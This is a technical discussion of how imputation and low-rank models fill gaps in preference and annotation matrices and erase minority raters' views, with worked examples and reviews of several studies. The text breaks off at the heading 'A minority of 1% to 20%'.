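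Suppose there are 80 raters of type A, who choose response 1 with probability 0.9, and 20 of type B, who choose it with probability 0.2. On average, eight type A raters and 16 type B raters choose response 2, which is 24% of the group, so the variance of their choices is 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182. If the model can't distinguish the types, it fills every cell with 0.24, the average probability of choosing response 2, and the filled-in values have no variance. If it can identify each rater's type, it fills the type A cells with 0.1 and the type B cells with 0.8. The variance of these values is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.078, which is 43% of the true variance; the other 57% comes from disagreement among raters of the same type.

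In practice, the model usually has some evidence about a rater's type. Suppose each rater has already judged two items that divide the types in the same way. Bayes' rule then gives the following predictions for a third item:

| Earlier choices | Share of raters | Chance of being type B | Predicted chance of choosing response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 twice | 65.6% | 1% | 11% |
| One of each | 20.8% | 31% | 32% |
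| Response 2 twice | 13.6% | 94% | 76% |

These predictions keep 27% of the variance.

This loss matters if raters of the same type hold different views. If one type A rater in ten firmly prefers response 2, the averages erase that person's view. But if every type A rater would pick response 2 one time in ten when asked repeatedly, the averages remove only inconsistency.

Even if all the disagreement within types is inconsistency, some smoothing remains. The raters' true probabilities of choosing response 2 are 0.1 and 0.8, but the predictions in the table run only from 0.11 to 0.76, with a fifth of the raters at 0.32. The variance of the predictions is 63% of the variance of the true probabilities. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes the same problem in estimates for many regions or patients at once. The best estimate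 for each individual is an average over what might be true of them, so the estimates as a group are less spread out than the true values. A correction from 1984 spreads them out to the right variance, but it can work poorly when the true distribution is skewed, as it is when most people belong to one type.

A simulation by van Buuren (2026), in *Predicting missing values*, shows what averages do to the rest of an analysis. He generated samples of 1,000 people with one outcome and two predictors, deleted half of the outcomes, and filled them in with either predicted averages or averages plus random noise. In the harder version, the predictors explained about a quarter of the variance:

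| Outcome column after filling | Truth | Predicted averages | Averages plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.04 |
| Share above the true top-10% cutoff | 10% | 5.4% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the main predictor | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mean squared error | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

Half of each filled column is real data, so the table understates the distortion in the filled cells. The second row is the most relevant to minority views, since nearly half of the extreme values disappear. The third row shows that predicted averages follow the predictors too closely, which in preference data would make people look more typical of their group than they are. In the example with two types, a researcher who analysed the averages would conclude that type determines opinion completely, when it explains 43% of the variance.

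The law guarantees shrinkage only if the predictions are the correct averages. A badly fitted model can increase the spread instead. When van Buuren ran softImpute, a program that fills gaps with a low-rank model, on the same data, the standard deviation rose to 1.73 and 17.7% of the values landed above the top-10% cutoff. He used the default settings, which apply no penalty to large values, and the matrix had only three columns, so the result probably reflects overfitting more than a general property of low-rank models.

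### Writing the likeliest answer or drawing one at random

Preference data often needs a definite choice in each cell, which the modeller can supply by most-likely or random-draw filling. The results for the 100 raters, on average, are:

| Information about each rater | Most-likely filling: response 2 | Most-likely filling: correct cells | Random draws: response 2 | Random draws: correct cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
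| None | 0% | 76% | 24% | 64% |
| One earlier judgment | 24% | 79% | 24% | 70% |
| Two earlier judgments | 13.6% | 83% | 24% | 73% |
| Exact type | 20% | 88% | 24% | 79% |

With no information, every rater has a 76% chance of choosing response 1, so most-likely filling assigns response 1 to all of them. With two earlier judgments from each rater, it assigns response 2 only to the 13.6% who chose response 2 both times. Raters who chose each response once have a 32% chance of choosing response 2, but most-likely filling assigns response 1 to all of them.

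More information doesn't always bring the share closer to the truth. With a single earlier judgment, the most likely choice is whatever the rater chose last time, so most-likely filling copies that judgment and happens to get the share exactly right. With a second judgment, predictions of individual judgments become more accurate, but the share moves further from the truth.

Even with exact knowledge of the types, most-likely filling gives response 2 a share of 20% instead of 24%. The overall error is small because the errors in the two groups partly cancel. Filling assigns response 1 to the eight type A raters who would choose response 2, and response 2 to the four type B raters who would choose response 1. The filled data therefore show no disagreement within either the large group or the small one.

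Random draws from a correct model give 24% on average in every row because, by the law of total expectation, the predicted probabilities averaged over all raters equal the overall share. If the model is wrong and gives everyone a 15% chance of choosing response 2, about 15% of the cells will get it.

With no history, though, the draws mostly assign response 2 to the wrong raters. Of the 24 who get it, about 19 are type A and five are type B, when the true numbers are eight and 16. Only about six of the 24 would have chosen it. If the types are known, the draws assign response 2 to the right number of raters of each type, and about 14 of the 24 would have chosen it.

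In every row, random draws also fill fewer cells correctly than most-likely filling does. Van Buuren explains that noise roughly doubles the squared error compared with predicted averages, because the true value and the draw differ from the prediction by separate random amounts of about the same size. A test that counts only correct cells will therefore favour most-likely filling.

Another drawback is that the filled share varies from one set of draws to the next. With 100 empty cells and no history, the number of raters who get response 2 has a standard deviation of about four, so a share of 20% or 28% would not be unusual. *Exact balanced random imputation for sample survey data* (2016) removes this extra variation from survey totals by choosing random terms that cancel out. The equivalent here would be to give response 2 to exactly 24 raters chosen at random, which fixes the share but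 still leaves to chance which raters get it.

Drawn judgments can also make a dataset look more informative than it is. Suppose the 24% comes from 100 real judgments and a model draws another 900. The usual formula for 1,000 judgments gives a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, but the true standard error is above four points because the estimate still depends on 100 people. *The ‘Why’ behind including ‘Y’ in your imputation model* (2023) warns about this understatement. Multiple imputation addresses it by filling the matrix several times and comparing the results.

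The modeller's method of drawing responses determines whether the draws preserve combinations of views. On two items that divide the types in the same way, 13.6% of raters would choose response 2 both times. Independent draws made without using a rater's history produce that combination in only 0.24², or 5.8%, of rows. If the model draws a type for each rater and uses it for the whole row, the combination appears in 13.6% of rows.

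### How a low-rank model can lose a small group

A low-rank model can fail to capture a minority's preferences even when no ratings are missing. Suppose 90 raters approve exactly the 20 items in one set, and the other ten raters approve exactly the 20 items in another. With approvals as ones and everything else as zeros, the matrix has 100 rows, 40 columns and two separate blocks of ones.

The singular value decomposition finds one pattern for each block. The pattern's strength, called its singular value, is the square root of the number of ones in the block: √1,800 ≈ 42 for the large group and √200 ≈ 14 for the small one. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (Liu, Baek and Eliassi-Rad, 2023) proves that each pattern the model keeps reduces the total squared error by the square of its singular value. A model with one pattern therefore keeps 90% of the squared total (1,800 of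 2,000) and gets 95% of the cells exactly right, but it predicts that the ten raters in the small group approve nothing.

Keeping both patterns may not be enough if the model also has a penalty on large values. Under the penalty from the matrix factorization formula earlier, with full data and no offsets, each singular value falls by $\lambda$. The predictions for cells that should be 1 then become:

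| Penalty $\lambda$ | Large group | Small group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 15 | 0.65 | 0 |

The penalty subtracts the same amount from both patterns, so the weaker one loses a larger fraction of its strength.

Most matrix factorization models start from an offset for each item, its average rating, which here is 0.9 for the first set and 0.1 for the second. With no patterns, such a model predicts the majority's tastes for the ten dissenters, rather than no tastes at all. With one pattern, it can fit both groups perfectly, because they differ from the averages in opposite directions. A third group with its own set of items would need a second pattern. Small size alone therefore doesn't prevent a group from being fitted well, but a model with too few patterns will usually fit a small group worse than a large one.

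Liu and colleagues found a similar effect in data on 1,867 users of the music service LastFM and 1,529 artists. To halve its initial error, the model needed an average of 78 patterns for the most popular tenth of artists and 455 for the least popular tenth. For one artist, Claudia Leitte, it needed more than 1,000 patterns to bring the error below 20%. These results are about unpopular items rather than unusual raters, but a minority's favourite items are often unpopular. Popular artists posed a different problem, because some of the strongest patterns each described little more than one popular artist. Such a pattern can't help predict whether a user who has never played that artist would like their music.

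In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2025) study matrices with the same two-block structure. They model a recommender that discards every pattern whose singular value is below a limit. In the example, any limit between 14 and 42 would remove the small group's preferences. They also prove that the recommender can lose a small group's preferences before it discards any pattern. If no recorded judgment shows a minority rater liking a minority item, the recommender can fill those items' columns with zeros without contradicting the data or making the matrix more complex. Other equally simple matrices may also fit the data, but they focus on the one with the most zeros.

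Sparse data makes this much more likely for a small group. If 1% of the cells in the example hold judgments and the gaps are random, the chance that the data includes none of the small group's 200 approvals is 13%. For the large group's 1,800 approvals, the chance is about one in 70 million. For the loss to occur, the gaps also have to fall in particular cells. In one of Fedorova and colleagues' examples, as few as two of 100 cells determine whether it occurs.

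### When dissenters leave the cells empty

So far, the gaps have had nothing to do with what raters think. Statisticians distinguish three reasons why a value might be missing, which Frisch, Leger and Grandvalet (2020) set out in *Learning from missing data with the Latent Block Model*:

- **Missing completely at random:** the chance of a gap doesn't depend on any of the data. An example is a computer that assigns items to raters by lottery.
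- **Missing at random:** the chance of a gap depends on data the modeller has, but not on the missing judgment itself once those data are taken into account.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a gap depends on the missing judgment, even given everything in the data.

Suppose the data record each rater's type, and the 20 type B raters answer only one time in four, whatever they think. The missing judgments are then missing at random. On average, type A gives 80 judgments, eight of them for response 2, and type B gives five, four of them for response 2. The recorded share for response 2 is 12 out of 85, or 14%. But the type B raters who answered are representative of the 15 who didn't, so a model can fill each gap by drawing response 2 with a probability of 80%. This adds an average of 12 judgments for response 2 and brings its share back to 24%.

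Now suppose that anyone who would choose response 2 skips the item two times in three, perhaps because they expect disapproval, while everyone else answers. The data contain 76 judgments for response 1 and eight for response 2, a share of 9.5%. Filling the gaps with random draws at that rate leaves the share at 9.5%. Giving the model each rater's type raises it only to 14%, because the recorded judgments understate support for response 2 within both types. All 16 empty cells should hold response 2, but even then only about six do. Random draws can't correct this because they use probabilities that are too low.

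The second case seems plausible for preference data when raters choose what to discuss, as in PRISM. Frisch and colleagues also cite a 2007 study that found that how often people rate something tends to depend on how much they like it.

Their own solution is to model absence along with opinion. They start from the latent block model, which sorts the rows into groups and the columns into groups, and gives each combination of a row group and a column group its own probability of a "yes". For parliamentary votes, the rows are members and the columns are the texts they vote on. Frisch and colleagues add a formula for the chance that member $i$ casts a vote on text $j$:

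$$\log \frac{P(\text{vote})}{P(\text{no vote})} = \mu + A_i + C_j \pm (B_i + D_j)$$

The sign is plus if the member supports the text and minus if they oppose it. $A_i$ describes how often the member votes in general, and $C_j$ describes how many votes the text gets. $B_i$ and $D_j$ describe how much turnout depends on support. If both $B_i$ and $D_j$ are zero, the model treats absence as uninformative about the missing vote.

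Suppose half of a group supports a text, $\mu + A_i + C_j$ is 0, and $B_i + D_j$ is 1. Supporters then vote 73% of the time and opponents 27% of the time, so 73% of the recorded votes are "yes". A model that leaves out the reason for absence would estimate strong support for the text. The extended model can attribute part of that majority to turnout.

To test this, Frisch and colleagues generated matrices with 100 rows and 100 columns, three groups of each, and 35% of the values missing. They then made the chance that a value was missing depend more strongly on the value itself. The error of the model that accounted for this dependence stayed roughly constant, close to the best achievable rate of 12%. The error of the model that assumed values were missing at random rose until it was almost as bad as assigning groups at random, which would be wrong 89% of the time. But the data came from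 the same kind of model that performed well, which gave that model an advantage it might not have on real judgments.

They also applied the model to 1,256 ballots held in the lower house of the French parliament in 2018. Of the possible votes by the 577 members, 85% were missing, including a few abstentions that the researchers counted as absences. The model with informative absence scored better on a statistical criterion that weighs fit against complexity. It also needed fewer groups (14 of members and 14 of texts) than the model that assumed values were missing at random (19 and 23). Opposition members were more likely to vote when they supported a text, which makes sense because they are in the minority and need every vote to pass their own amendments. Their missing votes are therefore more likely to be "no" than their recorded votes are.

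Nobody knows how the absent members would have voted, so the parliamentary data can't confirm those predictions. Missing data generally poses this problem, because different assumptions about why values are missing can fit the recorded data equally well and imply different values for the gaps. The French data also filled 15% of the matrix, over 200 times the density of PRISM, and the researchers could check the groups independently against party membership.

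### Why sharing information can still help a minority

When a rater has made only one or two judgments, filling gaps with other raters' data may be more accurate than relying on that rater's record alone. Pulling a prediction toward other raters introduces bias, but it also reduces the error from having so little data, and this reduction can outweigh the bias.

In the example with two types, suppose we want to estimate each rater's probability of choosing response 2. One method uses the share of times the rater has chosen it so far. The other uses Bayes' rule with the correct probabilities and sizes for both types, as before. The table shows the typical error (the root mean squared error) in percentage points:

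| Judgments per rater | Type A, own record | Type A, shared model | Type B, own record | Type B, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 40 | 36 |
| 2 | 21 | 11 | 28 | 31 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 9 | 2 | 13 | 5 |

Sharing helps the majority at once. For the minority, it makes little difference at first and does slight harm with two judgments, because a type B rater who chose one of each looks more like type A. With ten judgments, the shared model can usually identify the minority raters, so the smoothing removes mostly noise, and the typical error for these raters is less than half what it would be using only their own records.

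This benefit requires the model to include type B. If it has only one type and no way to adjust for individuals, it predicts 24% for everyone, which is 56 points too low for type B raters no matter how many judgments they provide. A real model also has to learn the types from the data, which is harder for the smaller type.

*Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (2026) derives a related result for group averages. Any amount of shrinkage makes the estimates vary less from sample to sample than the raw averages, and the smaller group's estimate is shrunk the most. The paper describes this as appropriate because a small group's raw average is the least reliable. However, it also means that the small group's estimate moves furthest from its own data, which improves the estimate if the group looked unusual by chance but worsens it if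 the group really is unusual.

Theory also supports low-rank models. *Recommendations from Sparse Comparison Data* (Sankagiri, Etesami and Grossglauser, 2025) considers raters who each compare a few pairs of items. If $r$ patterns describe everyone's preferences and $n$ is the number of raters plus the number of items, the total number of comparisons needed to recover all the preferences grows roughly in proportion to $n r^2 \log n$. Without shared patterns, the modeller would have to learn every item's value to every rater separately. The constant in the theorem is very large, but the simulations suggest that far less data can be enough. In one simulation with 2,000 raters, 3,000 items and three patterns, the formula used to set the dataset's size gives about 160 comparisons per rater.

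When the conditions hold, the method recovers everyone's preferences, including those of minority raters. But the conditions are demanding. The training data must contain the exact probability of each choice instead of the choice itself, raters and pairs must appear uniformly at random, and the algorithm must start close to the right answer. The amount of data that guarantees success grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values. In the example with 90 and ten raters, this ratio is 3, so the guarantee requires 9 times as much data as it would for two equal groups, all else equal. If the minority were one rater in 100, the factor would be 99. The simulations use a ratio of only 1.1, so their patterns are almost equally strong and none represents a small group.

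## Tests that hide known labels and predict them

A researcher can test a model's predictions by removing some real judgments from the matrix, fitting the model to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the removed judgments. The three studies below did this with labels on texts and videos and with answers to opinion surveys. None used choices between two responses, but the matrix has the same form.

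### Six datasets and three ways to fill them

Lowmanstone, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Imputation to Individualize Predictions*, treated predicting individual raters' labels as filling in a table. They took six datasets of short texts and hid 5% of the labels in each, spread over as many texts and raters as possible. Then they tried three models. Kernel matrix factorization is a variant of matrix factorization that can capture more complex patterns. Neural collaborative filtering uses a neural network to combine the vectors for raters and texts. Multitask is a language model that reads the text and has a separate output for each rater.

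Neural collaborative filtering had the smallest error on the hidden labels in four datasets, and Multitask had the smallest in the other two. Kernel matrix factorization never beat neural collaborative filtering. On the datasets with five possible labels, the best model's typical error was 0.6 to 0.9 points. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that predicts each text's average label, so it's hard to tell how much any of the models learned about individual raters.

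Lowmanstone and colleagues then filled every gap and measured the remaining disagreement, which is the share of a text's labels that differ from its most common label. The table gives the average changes after filling with neural collaborative filtering.

| What raters judged | Scale | Labels per text | Density | Change in variance | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How widely people accept a rule of thumb | 0 to 4 | 5 of 102 raters | 5% | −0.088 | −0.060 |
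| Sentiment | −2 to 2 | 4–5 of 1,481 | 0.3% | −0.312 | −0.106 |
| Hate speech | 0 or 1 | 3–4 of 18 | 17–22% | −0.004 | −0.006 |
| Offensiveness | 0 to 1 | 3 of 304 | 1% | −0.044 | +0.044 |
| Politeness | 1 to 25 | 5 of 219 | 2% | −6.987 | +0.18 |

The sixth dataset, Social Chemistry, consists of rules of thumb and is more densely labeled. Each of its 400 texts has 50 labels from a pool of 100 raters. Variance fell there too, as the theory of smoothing predicts.

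Disagreement can rise while variance falls, as happened for politeness, because labels on a 25-point scale can be close together without being identical. If five raters give scores of 3, 3, 8, 17 and 22, the variance is 59 and 60% of them disagree with the most common score. If the filled labels are spread evenly over the scores from 9 to 13, the variance is only 2, but 80% disagree with whichever score is counted as the most common.

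Small samples also distort the comparison. Suppose 30% of all raters hold the minority view on a text with two possible labels. If only three raters label it, the most common label fits the sample better than it fits the population, and the measured disagreement averages 21%. A perfect model that filled in the other raters' labels would raise it to 30%. So the rise for offensiveness doesn't show that the model preserved disagreement, and the falls in the first three rows probably understate how much it removed. Perfect filling would also leave variance unchanged or raise it, depending on whether the formula corrects for small samples, so any fall in variance is a sign of smoothing.

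The same problem affects the comparison of soft labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match, to measure how far each text's soft label moved. For neural collaborative filtering, the average was 0.030 in Social Chemistry, with 50 labels per text, and 0.233 for the rules of thumb, with five. Much of this gap may have nothing to do with the model. If 24% of raters hold a minority view, there is a 25% chance that none of five raters holds it, and a correct prediction of 24% then looks like an error. Averaged over all possible samples, a perfect model would score about 0.12 against five raters and 0.01 against 50. In Social Chemistry, the original labels also make up half of each filled soft label, which keeps the divergence low.

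For one rule of thumb in Social Chemistry, neural collaborative filtering predicted the middle label for 75% of raters, a far larger share than chose it among the 50 raters who judged the rule.

### Whether filled labels are useful

Training a model on filled labels should improve it if those labels are accurate, because it has far more data. Lowmanstone and colleagues trained Multitask on the real labels alone and on filled datasets, then tested it on real labels that neither the imputer nor the trained model had seen. They scored it with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of each kind of label that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that kind that are correct.

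Filling the gaps generally made predictions worse. The clearest drop was in politeness, where the F1 score for predicting the majority label fell from 0.38 to 0.34 when a separate Multitask model filled the gaps, and to 0.22 when neural collaborative filtering did. Yet neural collaborative filtering had predicted the hidden politeness labels with a smaller error than Multitask (3.69 points against 4.41), so a researcher who chose the imputer by that test would have ended up with the worse training data. The test used squared error, which favors guesses near the middle of the scale, while the F1 score counts only exact matches. Multitask may also have benefited from training on labels produced by another Multitask model.

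The next table breaks down the scores for individual raters by how much people disagreed about the text in the original data:

| Dataset | Disagreement | Real labels only | With filled labels | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Low | 0.965 | 0.968 | +0.3% |
| | Medium | 0.721 | 0.654 | −9% |
| | High | 0.717 | 0.654 | −9% |
| Politeness | Low | 0.481 | 0.352 | −27% |
| | Medium | 0.293 | 0.203 | −31% |
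| | High | 0.193 | 0.121 | −37% |
| Social Chemistry | Low | 0.608 | 0.604 | −1% |
| | Medium | 0.590 | 0.581 | −2% |
| | High | 0.404 | 0.394 | −2% |

Lowmanstone and colleagues describe the loss as fairly consistent across levels of disagreement, apart from the small gain on hate speech. In absolute terms, scores on the politeness data fell most on the texts people agreed about. Scores clearly fell more on contested texts only in the hate speech data, and the differences in Social Chemistry are smaller than the variation between test runs. The average for hate speech is misleading because raters largely agreed on 74% of the texts. The overall score fell by just one point, from 0.89 to 0.88, but the score on the other 26% fell by more than six points.

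Filled labels did seem to help in one experiment. Lowmanstone and colleagues took the 30 raters with the fewest labels in each dataset and asked ChatGPT to predict one hidden label per rater. The prompt contained up to 30 of the rater's real labels, 30 labels filled in by neural collaborative filtering, or both. Filled labels alone beat real labels alone in five of the six datasets. The score rose most in the sentiment dataset, from 0.31 with real labels to 0.60 with filled ones, and fell in the politeness dataset, from 0.14 to 0.07.

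Guesses about a person are probably not better evidence than that person's own labels. Lowmanstone and colleagues suspect that the prompts with filled labels did better because they contained more examples, since many of these raters had far fewer than 30 real labels. One of their control experiments suggests that the format of the prompt also mattered. For raters with plenty of labels, they put real labels into the prompt designed for filled ones. The sentiment score was 0.51, compared with 0.06 for real labels in the usual prompt, even though there were enough real examples for both. ChatGPT's answer counted as correct only if it contained the right label and nothing else, so a prompt that encouraged extra words would score badly whatever examples it contained.

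The scores are also uncertain because each is based on about 30 hidden labels, or 18 for hate speech, which has only 18 raters. They are also the best results from several prompts. In another experiment, ChatGPT predicted a label for one of three raters described in the prompt. Replacing real labels with filled ones lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.59 for offensiveness and from 0.43 to 0.31 for Social Chemistry.

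### Filling from similar raters

SimLabel, which fills a rater's gaps using the raters most similar to them, has produced better results. Zhang, Lian and colleagues tested it on their video dataset, AMER2, in which each of the ten raters left between 76% and 91% of the clips unlabeled. They compared three ways of training the raters' models: skipping the gaps, using soft labels for them, and using soft labels while also writing confident predictions into the matrix. With the best of three model designs, average accuracy rose from 86% with the first method to 88% with the second and 90% with the third. The other two designs gained four or five points between the first method and the third.

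The paper gives results for each rater, and the average doesn't appear to hide a failure for any of them. With the best design, every rater's final accuracy was between 86% and 93%. For the rater who had labeled the fewest clips, accuracy rose from 87% to 92%.

However, the gain from writing labels into the matrix may be less reliable than it appears. At the best confidence threshold, 0.6, this step raised accuracy two points above soft labels alone. At a threshold of 0.8, which fills fewer cells, accuracy was two points lower than with soft labels alone for all three designs. Zhang, Lian and colleagues suggest that too few predictions reached the higher threshold. That would explain a smaller gain, but not why filling a few cells with very confident predictions was worse than filling none. Differences between training runs could be responsible, and the paper gives no error bars for these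 scores.

Zhang, Lian and colleagues also measured whether the predictions preserve who agrees with whom. Their metric compares the correlations between raters in the real labels with those in the predictions, and lower values are better. On AMER2, soft labels reduced it from 0.22 to 0.17 with the best design. This metric tests whether minority views are preserved more directly than accuracy does, because a model that predicted the majority's labels for everyone would get the correlations wrong. But the published comparison covers only soft labels and omits the step that writes labels into the matrix, which can inflate the agreement between raters.

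The STREET dataset allows a cleaner test because it has no gaps. It records ten raters' impressions of how happy, healthy, safe, lively and orderly city scenes look. When Zhang, Lian and colleagues removed 40% of the labels at random, SimLabel was three to nine percentage points more accurate than models that skipped the gaps. For safety, it raised the best design's accuracy from 46% to 54%. In an earlier version of the paper, whose figures differ somewhat, the best design gained four or five points with 20% of the labels removed and six or seven with 40%, so SimLabel seems to help more when data is scarcer.

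In AMER, the predecessor of AMER2, ten of the 13 raters labeled about a fifth of the 5,207 clips each, and the best design predicted their labels with 95% to 97% accuracy. The other three labeled nearly every clip, but the same design reached only 57% to 73% accuracy for them, despite having five times as many labels to learn from. Zhang, Lian and colleagues don't explain the difference. The sparse raters may have received easier clips. If so, the high accuracy on those clips is weak evidence that the design can predict the missing labels, which belong to clips those raters never saw.

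SimLabel also improved accuracy for those three raters by 12 to 17 points, although each had left only five to 20 clips unlabeled. Filling so few gaps could not have produced the improvement, which perhaps came from parts of the model that all raters share.

AMER2 is also a weak test for minority views because of how its raters were chosen. Zhang, Lian and colleagues tested graduate students on ten clips, using labels that five experts had agreed on as the correct answers, and removed anyone who failed. This also excludes people who consistently read emotions differently from the experts.

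### Hidden answers in opinion surveys

In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) changed which answers they hid and how they scored the predictions. They used 140 questions from 14 surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. For each question, they sampled 500 people and hid half of the answers either at random, based on the person's political ideology, or based on the answer itself. The models still received each person's ideology and 11 other characteristics, such as age, religion and income.

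For each method, they estimated the slope of a line relating people's ideology to their answers, with both in standard deviations, and compared it with the slope among everyone who had answered. They scored the methods on two measures rather than on how many answers they got right. The first is the size of the error in the slope. The second, coverage, is how often a 95% confidence interval contains the correct slope, which should be 95% of the time. A method that fills gaps with overconfident guesses produces intervals that are too narrow or in the wrong place, so its coverage is too low.

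The table shows the median error, followed by the coverage:

| Method | Hidden at random | Depends on ideology | Depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the gaps empty | 0.040, 96% | 0.046, 91% | 0.062, 89% |
| Multiple imputation | 0.038, 96% | 0.047, 95% | 0.052, 88% |
| TabPFN | 0.039, 94% | 0.041, 89% | 0.047, 86% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 100 examples | 0.035, 91% | 0.044, 88% | 0.048, 88% |
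| Qwen3-30B, 100 examples | 0.036, 84% | 0.061, 78% | 0.050, 85% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no examples | 0.045, 76% | 0.064, 65% | 0.049, 78% |

The table's version of multiple imputation fills each gap with the answer of a real person whose predicted answer is similar, and repeats this five times to reflect the uncertainty. TabPFN is a neural network pretrained on tables of data. The last three rows show language models that estimated the probability of each answer from a description of the person and, in two cases, the answers of 100 similar people.

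The better language model matched multiple imputation and TabPFN on error, but multiple imputation had the best coverage overall. It also ran in seconds, while gpt-oss-120b with 100 examples took about 15 minutes per question on much faster hardware. Holtdirk and colleagues conclude that multiple imputation remains the better default. When the gaps were random, leaving them empty did about as well as filling them.

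Holtdirk and colleagues also compared most-likely filling with random draws, using TabPFN's predicted probabilities for both. When the gaps depended on ideology, random draws had an error of 0.041 and a coverage of 89%, while most-likely filling had an error of 0.145 and a coverage of 33%. Since the probabilities were the same, the difference came entirely from how each method turned them into answers.

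Measuring accuracy would not have shown which methods worked. When answers were hidden at random, the ranking of ten methods by accuracy was almost unrelated to their ranking by error in the slope (a correlation of 0.09). When the gaps depended on the answer itself, language models without examples came closest to the true share of each answer, because they hadn't learned from the skewed answers that remained. But they were among the worst on coverage. They got roughly the right number of people on each side of a question but lost the connection between people's answers and their ideology. Holtdirk and colleagues found that five earlier studies of language models filling in surveys had all mainly measured individual accuracy.

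The language models' performance also depended on the topic. Coverage for multiple imputation was at least 86% on each of the 14 surveys. For the language models with 100 examples, it fell as low as 76% with gpt-oss-120b and 50% with Qwen3-30B. The lowest values came from surveys on race and on gender and leadership. Holtdirk and colleagues then picked a question on which Qwen3-30B had done badly, about how being ambitious affects a woman's chances of becoming a top executive, and repeated the experiment 100 times with randomly hidden answers. With 100 examples, Qwen3-30B shifted the slope by 0.14 on average and had a coverage of 19%. Choosing answers at random, with every option equally likely, shifted it by only 0.09. On a question about misleading videos, picked because the model had done well, its coverage was 96%.

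Holtdirk and colleagues break these results down by topic, not by demographic group or type of respondent, and a single slope can't show whether a model predicted a small group's answers correctly. Suppose 15 of the 500 people are conservatives who give the typical liberal answer, and about half of their answers are hidden. If a model gives all of these people the typical conservative answer instead, the slope changes by roughly 0.03. That is smaller than the median error of every method in the table, so the model could misrepresent this group without its score standing out.

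### Why hidden cells are easier than real gaps

A researcher can only hide a judgment that exists, so the test covers only items that raters chose or received. A useless model can therefore score well. In the earlier example, people who would choose response 2 often skip the item, so the data contain 76 judgments for response 1 and eight for response 2. A model that always predicts response 1 gets about 90% of hidden judgments right, but it fills all 16 real gaps incorrectly because they should contain response 2.

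Something similar could happen with PRISM, where raters wrote their own prompts. A hidden score comes from a conversation the rater started, usually about something they cared about or were curious about, while the scores that are actually missing are for responses to other people's prompts. Hiding a score in PRISM also almost always leaves its column empty, so the test only works for models that read the text.

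Hiding cells at random also spreads the loss evenly. After Zhang, Lian and colleagues removed another 40% of the labels in AMER2, the average rater still had about 290, and no rater systematically lost the clips they had labeled unusually. Uneven gaps can be much harder to fill. In the surveys, one of the simpler methods that Holtdirk and colleagues tried gives a person the most common answer among the ten most similar people. Its coverage was 86% when answers were hidden at random and 51% when the gaps depended on ideology. Even their harder settings hid answers to only one question at a time and left everything else about the person visible, whereas a typical rater in a preference dataset has judged almost none of the items.

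The test may also include very few labels from a small group. Hiding 5% of the politeness labels gives about 1,080 hidden labels. A group that makes up 3% of the raters would supply roughly 32 of them if everyone labeled equally often. If its members differ from the majority on one text in ten, only about three of those hidden labels would reflect the difference, and a model that gets all three wrong loses 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. To measure how well the model predicts this group's views, a researcher would have to hide far more of its members' labels on the texts where they differ, which requires knowing who the members are.

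## Tests on preference data with known groups of raters

When researchers hide real judgments, they often can't tell which ones came from a small rater type. They can avoid this problem by inventing the raters and deciding what each one prefers, so that every cell of the matrix has a correct answer. But invented groups are less realistic, because the members of each group usually all want exactly the same thing. Real preference data has no correct answers for the empty cells, and researchers have to infer from the recorded judgments whether raters differ in any consistent way.

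### Groups of equal size

Choi and colleagues tested CoPL, which connects raters through chains of shared judgments, on 10,000 simulated raters. In one version, half of the raters put helpfulness first and the other half put honesty first. Another version had four groups, adding one that favoured instruction-following and one that favoured truthfulness. The table shows how often three kinds of reward model picked the response a rater preferred, in pairs that weren't in the matrix.

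| Reward model | Two groups, 8 judgments per rater | Four groups, 16 judgments per rater |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled model for everyone | 61.8% | 56.2% |
| CoPL | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| One model per group, with the groups known | 64.5% | 61.5% |

With a small language model, CoPL helped more with four groups than with two, where a single reward has fewer conflicting preferences to fit. With two groups, the pooled model beat all four of the other personalized methods. With a larger language model and two groups, the pooled model scored 62.0%, CoPL 63.9% and the model given each rater's group 66.8%, so CoPL achieved about 40% of the gain from having the group labels.

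Choi and colleagues also split the two-group test into pairs on which the groups agree and pairs on which they disagree. The pooled model scored 74.5% on the agreed pairs and 49.9% on the contested ones, which implies that about half of the pairs were contested. A pooled model can't do better than 50% on contested pairs here, because any answer is right for half the raters and wrong for the other half. Choi and colleagues describe CoPL's accuracy on contested pairs as comparable to that of the model that knows the groups. But if CoPL matched the pooled model on the agreed pairs, its overall score implies an accuracy of only about 54% on the contested ones. They suspect that small language models miss subtle differences between responses, which would limit even a model that knows the groups.

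CoPL did much better at imputation, where other raters have judged the same pairs. It predicted 85% of the missing judgments correctly with two groups and 90% with four. But training the reward model on these predictions didn't improve its accuracy on new pairs, which went from 63.8% to 62.8% with two groups and from 62.6% to 62.3% with four. These drops may be due to chance, since results varied by up to 0.7 points between runs, but so many extra labels should have produced a clear gain if they were informative. Choi and colleagues also used the predictions to train separate reward models for ten raters from each group. These scored 58% with two groups and 55% with four, both below the pooled model.

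All of these tests used groups of equal size, so they can't show whether predictions drift toward a majority. Choi and colleagues varied how many pairs each rater judged, which hardly affected CoPL's accuracy. Every new rater shared priorities with 2,500 or 5,000 existing raters, so the tests don't include a rater who resembles nobody, the case in which CoPL seems most likely to fail. Tests with unequal groups would also need a separate score for each group, because average accuracy can hide low accuracy for a minority.

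### A minority of 1% to 20%

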